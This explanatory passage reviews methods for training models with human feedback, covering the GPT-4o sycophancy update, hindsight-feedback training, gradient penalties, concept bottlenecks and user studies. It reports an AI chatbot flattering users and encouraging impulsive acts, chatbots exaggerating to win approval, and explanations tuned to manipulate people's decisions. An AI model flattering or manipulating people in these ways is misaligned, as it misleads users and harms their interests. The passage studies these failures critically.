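A reward model can also predict people's approval accurately and still lead to bad behaviour, because people sometimes approve of answers that don't serve them. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

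According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The thumbs ratings are the leading explanation, but they haven't been proven to be the cause. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the same update without the new reward. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and included fresher data.

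The failure of the pre-release checks is better documented. The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the update's training had rewarded, and was unlikely to reveal that approval was the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went with the users' ratings. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let qualitative concerns block a launch.

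Collecting more comparisons, the remedy for over-optimisation, doesn't work here. It would help a reward model predict approval, but if users approve of flattery, training on more accurate predictions produces more flattery. The same applies when raters approve of a persuasive answer because they can't see that it is wrong. Developers need to ask people a different question, or ask the same question later.

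### Rewarding later outcomes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried asking later. Someone who has just talked to a shopping chatbot has to guess whether its advice was good, and the chatbot can influence the guess by exaggerating. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

1. A user asks the chatbot about several products and decides what to buy, if anything.
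2. A language model simulates the outcome, for instance whether the television really has the 8K resolution the user needed.
3. The evaluator sees the outcome and only then compares the chatbot's service with an alternative.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these comparisons, with either reinforcement learning or DPO.

The simulation may contain errors, but it must not depend on what the chatbot told the user, so that the chatbot can't increase its reward by making false promises.

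During training, a language model also played the user and the evaluator. The researchers scored each purchase by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying £500 when the cheapest was £400 scored 0.8. The simulated users' satisfaction rose during training with both immediate and hindsight feedback, but their true utility rose only with hindsight feedback and fell below zero with immediate feedback.

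The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, who had to find products that met given requirements. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable, and could then keep or return it:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
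| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome are almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to choose the hindsight model. The experiment is good evidence that immediate approval can hide a large difference in usefulness. It is weaker evidence about training on human feedback, since neither chatbot learned from real people's ratings. The purchases were also imaginary, and the relevant outcome was a simple fact about a product. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with complicated, long-term consequences would need a more elaborate simulation.

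The bank could ask analysts to compare some alerts after customers had confirmed or denied the payments, instead of immediately after reading them. This would discourage alerts that sound convincing but mislead. But customers might take weeks to answer, or never answer. A sensible alert can also precede a wrong decision, so the bank would need many cases to judge the writing by outcomes.

Users' ordinary conversations offer much faster feedback. Besides thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a developer can record whether users rephrase a question or how long they keep talking. These signals cost little to collect and come from people with real needs, but they are ambiguous. A long conversation may mean the user is interested or the chatbot keeps failing to help. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a student who keeps asking for direct answers. A system trained on the student's behaviour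 would supply them, whereas one trained to help the student learn might offer hints.

Researchers have used past conversations to train personalised reward models, but Ziems and colleagues point out that the field lacks real-world benchmarks for preferences that change over months or years. The GPT-4o update is a warning against relying on users' immediate reactions, but developers could still learn from conversations in other ways. For example, a developer could train one AI tutor on students' reactions and another on their later exam results, then compare what new students learn from each.

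## Letting people correct a model's reasons and concepts

Labels, comparisons and later outcomes show which answers were right, but not why. A model can therefore learn to give right answers for a bad reason. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable scanner, which leaves a mark in the corner of the image. If every X-ray of a diseased lung in the training data has the mark and no healthy one does, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy by detecting the mark. It will fail at a hospital with a different scanner.

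More labels of the same kind won't fix this. The rules "the mark means disease" and "a shadow on the lung means disease" give the same answer for every image, so another thousand images would fit both. The hospital would need images with only the mark or only the disease, and it may have very few.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to prioritise care for pneumonia patients, which learned that asthma lowered the risk of returning to hospital. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the records had done well because they had received better care. A doctor could have pointed out the mistake in one sentence, whereas more records of the same kind would have reinforced it.

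### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues developed a loss function that takes such objections into account. It measures how much a model relies on a feature by the *input gradient*, the rate at which the model's output changes when the feature changes slightly. A person marks the features that should not matter, and training penalises large gradients there:

*L* = Σₙ −log *ŷ*ₙ(correct answer) + *λ*₁ Σₙ Σ_d (*A*_nd · ∂/∂*x*_nd Σ_k log *ŷ*_nk)² + *λ*₂ Σᵢ *θ*ᵢ².

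The first term is the usual prediction loss, summed over the examples *n*. In the second term, *A*_nd is 1 if the person has marked feature *d* as irrelevant in example *n* and 0 otherwise. *ŷ*_nk is the probability the model gives to answer *k*. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters.

In a tiny version of the X-ray problem, the model has two features, "shadow" and "mark", each equal to 1 when present. It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to get *z*, and gives disease a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)). With two possible answers, the derivative for the mark works out as its weight times (1 − 2*p*). For a diseased patient whose X-ray has both features, with *λ*₁ at 0.1 and the last term left out, the losses are:

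| Weight on shadow | Weight on mark | Probability of disease | Prediction loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.232 | 0.359 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.058 | 0.185 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 |

All three models have the same prediction loss, so the label provides no basis for choosing between them. The penalty is lowest for the model that ignores the mark.

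Developers usually choose a setting such as *λ*₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. Here the held-out images have the mark too, so this method would favour a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend making the prediction loss and the penalty roughly equal in size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger penalty kept the model from learning from the labels, so its predictions were no better than guesses.

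They tested the method on handwritten digits. An ordinary network classified 96% of the test images correctly. The researchers then added a small grey square to a corner of each image. Its shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained on these images scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the original level. The experiment shows that the loss works when the marks are correct. It did not test whether people would find the problem, because the researchers had added the squares themselves.

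People may not need to mark every image. In a simpler task with coloured patterns, the researchers had to mark about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to make the network switch rules. Fifty examples were enough if every training batch included some of them.

They also proposed a method for when nobody knows what the wrong reason is. The developer trains a model, marks its most influential features as irrelevant, trains another, and so on. An expert then chooses the model whose reasons make the most sense. For the digits, one repetition was enough to restore the original accuracy, though later models began to use the squares again.

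The penalty can reduce a feature's influence but can't reverse its direction. A doctor would want asthma to raise the predicted risk, but marking it as irrelevant only pushes its effect towards zero. She would need a rule about the direction of the effect, like the bank's rule that an older account should never raise the fraud score.

### Correcting explanations one case at a time

People often don't know which features to mark until they see what a model relies on. *Explanatory interactive learning*, which Teso and Kersting introduced in 2019, therefore shows them its reasons during training. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe the cycle:

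1. The algorithm chooses an example, as in active learning.
2. The model predicts its label, and a method such as LIME shows which parts of the example mattered.
3. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have mattered.
4. The system converts these marks into new training data or into a penalty like the one Ross and colleagues used.
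5. The developer retrains the model, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the time runs out.

The new training data consist of *counterexamples*, copies of the example with the same label but the irrelevant part changed. For the X-ray, the system could replace the scanner mark with random pixels and keep the label "disease". The mark then varies while the label stays the same, so it becomes less useful for prediction. Counterexamples work with any kind of model, but the penalty works only if the developer can compute the model's gradients.

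Schramowski and colleagues tested both methods on pictures of clothing with misleading patches in the corners. Without corrections, the network classified 48% of the test images correctly. Adding one counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%, which the penalty also achieved. A program simulated the user and found every misleading patch without making a mistake.

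A study of sugar beet leaves involved a real expert. The network had to tell healthy leaf samples from infected ones using images that record many wavelengths of light. Its accuracy was 99%, which was suspicious for such a hard task. Explanations showed that it recognised infected samples largely by the nutrient gel under the leaf. A plant scientist decided that the background was always a wrong reason, so the researchers applied the penalty to the background of every image. They then tested both versions on the original images and on images with the background replaced:

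| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Average colour of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The original test images also contain the misleading gel, so the fall from 99% to 95% doesn't mean that the corrected network is worse. But the researchers could not get the network to ignore the background completely when they used ordinary colour photographs, which contain less information about the leaf.

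The expert in this study made one general decision instead of correcting explanations case by case, so the study doesn't show how many corrections a person would need to make. The method also depends on explanations that accurately show what the model uses. Adebayo and colleagues found that some explanation methods highlight cues that a model doesn't use, and a person who corrects such an explanation is trying to fix a fault the model doesn't have.

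### Predicting concepts before the answer

Marking pixels is an awkward way for a radiologist to express what she knows, because she thinks in terms of bone spurs and narrowed joints. A *concept bottleneck model* uses such terms in its predictions. One part of the model, *g*, takes the input *x* and predicts a list of named concepts. Another part, *f*, takes only those concepts and predicts the answer, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The concepts are called a bottleneck because all the information must pass through them.

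The user can then correct a concept and see the new answer. Suppose the bank's model predicts whether a customer is travelling, and computes its fraud score from *z* = 1.6 − 2.4 × (probability of travelling), where 1.6 comes from the other concepts. It gives travelling a probability of 0.1, so *z* is 1.36 and the fraud score is 0.80. The analyst phones the customer, learns that the customer is on holiday, and changes 0.1 to 1. This lowers *z* to −0.8 and the fraud score to 0.31.

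Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed that almost any neural network can be trained to predict concepts first and then base its answer on them, if the training data include labels for the concepts. They graded the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays using 10 concepts, and identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes such as wing colour. Predicting concepts first did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where the typical error on a four-level scale of severity was 0.42 grades with the bottleneck and 0.44 without it. It was slightly less accurate for birds, where the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

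Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, but the corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from a radiologist using the model. The task also suits the method, because radiologists use these same concepts to decide the grade. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist and the model together might do better than either alone, but acknowledge that only a study with people could show this.

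The way developers train the model affects how well it responds to corrections. They can train *f* on the true concepts, or train both parts together by minimising

prediction loss + *λ* × concept loss.

When *f* was trained on the true concepts, the model was slightly less accurate without corrections but most accurate when all ten concepts were corrected. With joint training and a very small *λ*, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The model had adjusted its concepts to predict the grade, and they no longer meant what their names suggested.

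Concepts can also help a model rely less on misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of scenery for training and switched the scenery for the test. The ordinary network then got 63% of the birds wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48–50% wrong. Concepts such as black wings occur in many species, so the model sees them against many backgrounds. The protection was only partial, and a different set of concepts might have given less.

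Correcting a concept changes one prediction but not the model. If the bank's model fails to recognise that the next customer is on holiday, the analyst has to correct it again. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory that stores corrections and reuses them for similar cases. This lets the analyst influence later predictions, but one wrong correction can affect many payments.

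### Concepts with hidden information

The trouble Koh and colleagues had with joint training is an example of *leakage*, in which a concept's value contains information that its name doesn't cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of leakage as a predicted concept that reveals more about the final answer than the true concept would. For instance, the bank's model might use 0.52 for "travelling" when the shop is suspicious and 0.58 when it isn't. An analyst who changes either number to 1 also deletes what the model had recorded about the shop. The paper also describes a more obvious route for leakage, in which designers let the final part of the model use the input directly as well as the concepts.

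*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helped it to predict "male". Such leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy and may raise it. But according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), leakage makes a model harder to interpret and correct.

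Developers can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training examples, so that the labels carry no information, and retraining the model. If it still predicts the answers well, it must be getting the information in some other way. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this test and another on several designs. One leaked strongly because its final part predicted the answer from small differences in concept values. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

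Another safeguard is to let people see and approve the definition of each concept. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, did this for medical records, where labelling concepts patient by patient is slow. For example, the user starts the concept "anxiety" with one item, such as a diagnosis of generalised anxiety. The algorithm then proposes further items, such as a prescription for lorazepam, and the user accepts or rejects each one. To save the user time, the algorithm selects the 5% of items that would most improve the prediction, then proposes the one the user is most likely to accept, based on earlier answers. A patient has the concept if the record contains any item on the approved list. Because each concept is a yes-or-no value determined by a visible list, it leaves much less room for hidden information.

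After ten proposals per concept, the learned concepts matched the intended ones 78% of the time for psychiatric patients and 71% for restaurant reviews, compared with 65% and 61% for the next-best methods. But the approach was less accurate than a model without concepts. It predicted patients' later prescriptions correctly 61% of the time, compared with 67%, and restaurants' ratings 78% of the time, compared with 94%. The users were also simulated and accepted exactly the items on the researchers' list, whereas a real psychiatrist might hesitate over lorazepam, which doctors also prescribe for other conditions.

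### Wrong and uncertain corrections

Most tests of concept corrections assume that the person is always right. Collins (*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, 2023) questioned this assumption and collected soft labels, which record how sure people are, for the concepts in the bird photographs. Training on uncertain concept labels seemed to help models handle uncertain corrections.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) shows that correcting a model's concepts helps less when the corrections are less reliable. In an artificial task about robots, one bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate without corrections. When at most one uncertain concept per robot was corrected, accuracy rose to 91.8% with perfect corrections and 88.6% with the less reliable corrections in the "expert" condition, but was 83.9% with a language model's corrections. Correcting every uncertain concept instead of at most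 one made little difference when the corrections were perfect, but it lowered accuracy in the "expert" condition to 86.0%. People who aren't always right may therefore do better to correct one uncertain concept than all of them.

Users who change a model's concepts may not be trying to correct mistakes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), about half of experts' changes to concepts were corrections, and the rest were adjustments that let them see how the model would respond. Non-experts working with an accurate model mostly made adjustments. Making adjustments is a sensible way to learn about a model, but a system that stored every change as a correction would learn from adjustments that people never meant as corrections.

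### Studies of people steering models

Renner (2020), in *Designing for the Human in the Loop*, compared giving a model reasons with correcting its labels. In an online experiment, 180 people reviewed 20 emails that a simple model had sorted into "hockey" and "baseball". The model had learned from 16 emails and was 76.5% accurate. Some participants could correct its labels, some could name three important words in each email, and some could give no feedback. Half of each group also saw the words that had most influenced the model.

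When Renner later added the feedback to the model, labels raised its average accuracy to 83.6% and words raised it to 86.2%, so naming reasons improved the model more than labelling the same emails. Seeing an explanation made almost no difference to the quality of people's feedback, but it made them more frustrated and less trusting, mainly because it drew attention to the model's poor reasoning. Being able to give feedback made them less frustrated and more trusting.

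Of the participants who could give no feedback, 53% still expected the model to be right about an email it had previously got wrong. An analyst with the same belief might see no need to report errors. In a later study, Renner let people adjust a program that groups documents by topic. Participants disliked slow updates most, followed by updates that didn't follow their instructions. Unexpected changes elsewhere in the model annoyed some people and interested others.

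In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked whether healthcare workers could improve a model by changing its training data. The 70 participants, mostly young and with experience of caring for diabetes patients, had 15 minutes to improve a model that predicted diabetes. They could remove features, exclude patients with extreme values or accept automatic repairs. One group saw information about the data, such as suspicious zeros, another saw which features and rules the model used, and a third saw both.

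Of the participants who saw information about both the data and the model, 89% improved the model. The paper gives 59% for those who saw only information about the data and 40% for those who saw only information about the model, but these percentages fit the reported group sizes only if the two groups are swapped. Either way, the difference between these two groups was not significant. Seeing both kinds of information increased people's workload without changing their trust or understanding. In every group, manual changes succeeded more often than automatic ones. In separate interviews, however, six of the ten people who saw only information about the model worried that their own changes might harm it, and some wanted colleagues to review those changes.

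Geissler, Krupp and colleagues (2025), in *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)*, gave people more direct control. Their tool shows a model's internal representation of the data as a scatter plot, with similar examples close together. Users drag points or groups of points to where they think they belong, and training then balances fitting the labels against matching this arrangement. Fourteen participants adjusted an image classifier and a model that recognises physical activities from sensor data. The best runs were 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points more accurate than ordinary training.

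Participants in both studies could see the accuracy figures that the researchers later used to judge how well they had done. In the EXMOS study, they could try several changes and keep the version with the highest test accuracy, so some of the improvements may be due to chance. EXMOS had no group without explanations, and the group that saw both kinds of information was the smallest, with 18 people. If more people gave up in that group than in the other groups, those who remained may have been unusually persistent.

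HILL does not establish whether human intuition caused the gains. Many participants pulled each class together and pushed different classes apart, which a program could do automatically. Others moved similar classes closer together, and a few reversed their strategy when the results disappointed them. A comparison with automatic rearrangement would show whether people's knowledge of birds and aeroplanes contributed anything.

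### Correcting concepts in language models

Researchers have also combined concept bottlenecks with language models. In *Chat-CBM* (2025), a language model chooses the answer from the predicted concepts, which it receives as text. Users can correct a concept, remove it or add one that the designers never listed, without retraining. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of concepts with a written caption of the image. For the 20 categories that the model most often got wrong, adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points. But the researchers took the concept from the correct category, so the test resembles a user giving the model a hint when they already know the answer.

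*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds concepts into a model that generates text. Users can strengthen or weaken a concept while the model writes, without changing its parameters. In other language models, developers have to estimate after training how the model represents a concept, and their estimate depends on the method they use.

When people correct a concept in an X-ray, they are judging a fact, such as whether a bone spur is present. Strengthening a concept in a text instead expresses a preference, and a user who wants a less formal letter could also just ask for one. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compared written instructions with adjustments to the internal representations of existing models, and found that instructions worked best for keeping a concept out of the text. It did not test models with built-in concepts, which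 might do better. For now, a bank that wants its alerts to stop speculating about customers' motives should first try instructing the model not to.

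## Choosing a model by measuring how people use it

People who correct a model have to notice what is wrong with it and say so. Developers can also learn from people without asking their opinion, by timing them as they use a model or counting their correct decisions. If developers use these measurements to choose a model or guide further training, they are optimising for how well people perform with the model as well as how well it fits the data.

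### Putting response times into the objective

The bank could train hundreds of *decision trees*, charts of simple questions that end in "approve" or "decline", and find that many catch fraud about equally well. Some would be easier for an analyst to follow, and designers usually choose between them using a proxy for this, such as the number of questions. But Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, cite a case in which doctors preferred longer trees, so they measured how people used the models.

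Their aim is to find the model *M* that maximises

*p*(*X*|*M*) *p*(*M*),

where *X* is the data. The likelihood, *p*(*X*|*M*), is high when the model fits the data. The prior, *p*(*M*), expresses a preference among models regardless of the data. Designers normally write the prior as a formula, for instance one that favours trees with few questions. Lage and colleagues instead estimate it by showing people a model and a case, and timing how long they take to work out what the model would predict. For a case *x*, the *human-interpretability score* is

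HIS(*x*, *M*) = max-RT − mean-RT(*x*, *M*),

where mean-RT is people's average response time and max-RT is a cap. If the average exceeds the cap, the score is 0. The prior is proportional to the average score over all cases, which the researchers estimate from a small sample. If the cap is 60 seconds and analysts need 20 seconds on average to work out whether a tree would decline a payment, the tree scores 40 for that payment.

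A computer can check a model's accuracy cheaply, but every value of the prior requires a user study. The procedure therefore does the cheap part first:

1. The developer trains a large, varied collection of models and discards any below an accuracy threshold. The likelihood treats those that remain as equally good.
2. People answer questions about one of the remaining models, which gives an estimate of its prior.
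3. An algorithm uses the results so far to predict response times for the untested models, and chooses which model people see next.
4. When the budget for user studies runs out, the developer keeps the best model tested.

The threshold sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for readability. In one of the paper's tasks, the best trees were 83% accurate and the threshold was 80%.

People cannot follow a whole neural network in this way, so the method fits a small tree to the network's behaviour around each case and measures how quickly people can use that tree. The tree is a local explanation, like those LIME produces.

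### Deciding which model to test next

If the bank has 500 trees and can afford ten studies, it has to choose the ten carefully. Lage and colleagues use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that predicts unknown values from known values nearby and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. In this case, two trees are near each other if they give similar importance to the same features. For each untested model, the process gives an expected response time *μ* and an uncertainty *σ*. People next test the model with the lowest value of

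*μ* − *κσ*,

where *κ* sets how much the uncertainty counts. The researchers found that *κ* = 1 worked well.

Suppose tree A has an expected response time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and tree B has an expected time of 24 seconds with an uncertainty of 9. A scores 20 − 2 = 18 and B scores 24 − 9 = 15, so people test B next. B is probably slower than A, but it has a better chance of being very fast. With *κ* at 0, the algorithm would choose A, and B might never be tested.

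If people then take 26 seconds on B, the uncertainty about its time almost disappears and its score rises to about 26. The expected times of similar trees also rise, so a single study can rule out many candidates. If A is unlike B, A's score stays near 18 and it becomes the leading candidate for the next test.

### What the experiments found

Lage and colleagues used four datasets, but people took part in the experiments on only two:

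| Dataset | Examples | What the model predicts | Models trained | Accuracy threshold | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90,000 | An artificial category | 500 trees | 90% | None |
| Mushroom | 8,000 | Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 500 trees | 95% | 9 |
| Census | 20,000 | Whether a person earns over $50,000 a year | 500 trees | 80% | 7 |
| Covertype | 580,000 | The type of tree covering a piece of land | 250 neural networks | 75% | None |

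The researchers ran simulations on all four datasets to compare four proxies for readability: the number of nodes in a tree, the number of features it uses, the average number of steps to an answer, and the average number of different features used along the way. They treated one proxy as the truth and checked how its best model ranked under another. Some of these models ranked very low, so a designer who optimises the wrong proxy can miss the most readable model. Measuring the right proxy on a few cases worked better than measuring the wrong one on many. This supports asking people about a small sample, although the simulations left out the noise in people's response times.

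Machine-learning graduate students and postdocs took part in the human experiments. Each answered eight questions about each of ten models chosen by the algorithm, then about two models that did best on particular proxies. Average response times fell as the search went on. On the mushroom data, the search arrived at the tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths. On the census data, it arrived at the one with the fewest features. The algorithm had no access to these figures in either case.

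This suggests that different tasks call for different proxies, but the differences in response time were not statistically significant, and there was only one search per dataset. People were also about as fast with the best proxy models as with the final models. A designer might have found an equally readable tree with fewer studies by testing only the model that scored best on each proxy.

### Learning a representation from people's decisions

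Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, use human responses to train a model instead of choosing between finished ones. Their program turns each case *x* into a representation *φ*(*x*), such as a picture, and a person looks at it and decides. The aim is to minimise

Σᵢ *ℓ*(*y*ᵢ, *h*(*φ*(*x*ᵢ))),

where *h* is the person's way of deciding, *y*ᵢ is the correct answer and *ℓ* is the cost of a mistake. To train *φ* in the usual way, a developer has to calculate how the loss changes with each parameter. That calculation has to pass through *h*, and nobody has a formula for a person. The researchers therefore fit a small neural network, *ĥ*, to people's decisions and use it as a stand-in:

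1. People see the current representations and make decisions.
2. The developer trains *ĥ* to predict those decisions.
3. The developer adjusts *φ* so that *ĥ* would make better decisions.
4. People see the new representations, and the cycle repeats.

The stand-in needs to be accurate only for representations close to the ones people have just seen, because it just has to show which small changes would help. But each adjustment produces unfamiliar representations, so the developer has to keep testing with people.

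In the first experiment, 12 computer science students judged whether three-dimensional clouds of points, shown as flat scatterplots, formed an X or an O. The program learned the angle from which to show the points. The students' average accuracy rose from 68% in the first round to 91% in the fifth, and nine reached 100%. The students never learned whether their answers were right, so practice probably explains little of the improvement, though no comparison group kept the original angle. A program could classify the shapes perfectly from some angles that people found unintelligible, so training for machine accuracy alone would not have produced a useful picture.

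The second experiment used real loan applications and about 6,000 decisions by online workers. Workers saw the details of each loan beside a face that represented an automated adviser, not the applicant, and the program learned which expression to give the face. Workers judged 57.5% of loans correctly from the details alone and 69% with the trained face. They did about as well when shown a plain numerical prediction instead of the face, and the model alone judged 73% correctly.

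Shuffling the faces among loans with the same predicted decision made people less accurate, so the expressions conveyed more than "approve" or "deny". But even after thousands of decisions, the face did not make people more accurate than the number did. People who saw the face were more likely to say they had relied on the loan details at least as much as the advice (83%, compared with 47% for the number). That may matter to a bank that wants its staff to keep thinking, though it is self-reported.

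The third experiment shows what the method could do for people who have information the model lacks. Simulated doctors judged the risk to emergency patients and knew how long each had waited before seeking help. The model had no data on this delay, but race and income partly predicted it. When the model used race and income to improve its own accuracy, the doctors rarely added what they knew, and were right 89% of the time. Training on the doctors' decisions produced a model that left out those two features, and accuracy rose to 100%. However, the researchers wrote the rule the simulated doctors followed, and real doctors may not behave that way.

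### Training explanations on readers' decisions

A recent successor, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), applies the same method to written explanations. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about whether short texts came from a person or a language model. Each text came with a list of things to look for, but no verdict. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Leading language models had written the lists, which tended to point out signs of human authorship whether a person or a model had written the text.

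The researchers used these decisions to train a model to stand in for a human reader. Given a text and an explanation, it estimates the probability *q* that a person will answer correctly. They then trained a language model to write explanations, using a reward of log *q* minus penalties for length and for drifting from the starting model. The logarithm gives most weight to texts that mislead people. Raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the reward, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.18.

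The stand-in was crude but useful. Its ranking of two explanations of the same text matched people's results 64.1% of the time, with ties counting as half. In a randomised experiment, people who read explanations trained using the stand-in were right an estimated 63.8% of the time, 8 to 13 percentage points more than the comparison groups, which included people who saw no explanation, explanations trained on human preferences, or explanations trained on a language model's imitation of human decisions. Explanations trained in the same way also helped people guess a politician's party from a speech.

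These comparisons are strong evidence that training on decisions can work better than training on what people like. The study is not evidence of complementarity, because language models are good at recognising AI-written text and could do better than 63.8% without a human reader.

An explanation trained in this way can also achieve its aim without accurately describing the AI model. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) fitted models of human behaviour to the decisions of 272 people on four tasks, including predicting whether defendants would reoffend. They then used these models to search for lists of feature contributions that would push people towards a chosen answer. The lists looked like those from LIME or SHAP, but the search started from random numbers and required only that the contributions' total agree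 with the AI model's recommendation.

Li and Yin used the method to help people, and decisions improved in most tasks. When they instead used it to favour one group over another, people's decisions became less fair, and most people noticed nothing odd about the explanations. A bank could use the same technique to help analysts find fraud or to make them approve more payments, and the analysts might not be able to tell which the bank was doing.

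*Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023) proposes a safeguard for systems that support a prediction by showing similar past cases. If a separate model chooses the cases, they may persuade the user without reflecting how the predicting model reached its answer. The paper therefore trains one representation both to classify cases and to match people's judgements of similarity. The examples and the prediction then come from the same representation, though people could still find the examples convincing when the prediction is wrong.

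### Choosing what to show each person

The best form of help may also vary from one decision to the next. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) tested this with Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears word by word and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. A program always showed its best guess. It could also show its other guesses, similar past questions, highlighted words or a suggestion about when to answer, in 20 combinations.

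The selector was a *bandit algorithm*, which balances options that have worked well against options whose results are still uncertain, much as the *μ* − *κσ* rule does. Before each question, it predicted the player's score with each combination and chose one based on the predictions and their uncertainty. It then learned from the player's actual score. A correct answer earned 0.3 points halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end, to reflect the chance of beating an opponent.

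Twenty trivia enthusiasts answered 144 questions each. Those with the selector scored higher on average than those who saw every explanation, and higher than the program playing alone. In a second experiment, 20 online workers answered 60 questions each. Those with the selector scored roughly the same as the program alone and only slightly better than those who saw every explanation. Each experiment split its 20 players among several conditions, so a few strong players could have affected the comparison. The selector was also slow to learn. With the enthusiasts, it chose the list of other guesses most often at first and settled on highlighted words only after about 60 questions, which was as many as each online worker answered in total.

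In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a similar system on 80 people and found that its benefit depended on the task. Personalised help clearly beat any fixed kind in an image task where the researchers had made a model's advice reliable for some animals and a human panel's advice reliable for others. In a test of academic knowledge, most people did best with a language model's answers, and personalising the help was no better than always showing those answers. The bank would gain little from such a system if one display suited nearly every analyst.

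*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025), the closest successor to the work on decision trees, found no benefit from personalising the choice of model. In the study, 108 people with management experience used models that predicted demand for hired bicycles. For 53 of them, a bandit algorithm used their ratings to find a model they considered helpful among 92 with similar accuracy. The rest received one of the 92 at random. The business insights that participants then wrote were about equally good in both groups, averaging 1.82 points out of 6 with personalisation and 1.88 without.

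The 53 participants ended up with 44 different models, but assigning them models at random from the set of 92 would produce about 40 different ones, so the variety alone is weak evidence for Rosenberger and colleagues' view that people have distinct needs. The algorithm also learned from ratings of helpfulness instead of the quality of people's work, and the experiments on explanations have shown that the two can differ widely.

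*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,600 people played a game about controlling wildfires. An AI agent removed some of the available actions, and the player chose from the rest. A bandit algorithm tuned a single setting, how much choice to leave the player, according to performance. Players with this help did about 30% better than people playing alone and over 2% better than the agent alone. This is a clearer case of complementarity than the quiz results, and tuning one setting is much easier than comparing hundreds of models.

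### The cost of measuring people

Lage and colleagues first tried their method with online workers but gave up on this approach because the responses varied too much. In a pilot, 33 people used one tree and 24 used another. The first tree had a longer average response time (31.6 seconds versus 30.9) but a shorter median (26.9 seconds versus 30.3). A full search with groups of this size would have cost around $1,000, and noise might still have determined which model was chosen.

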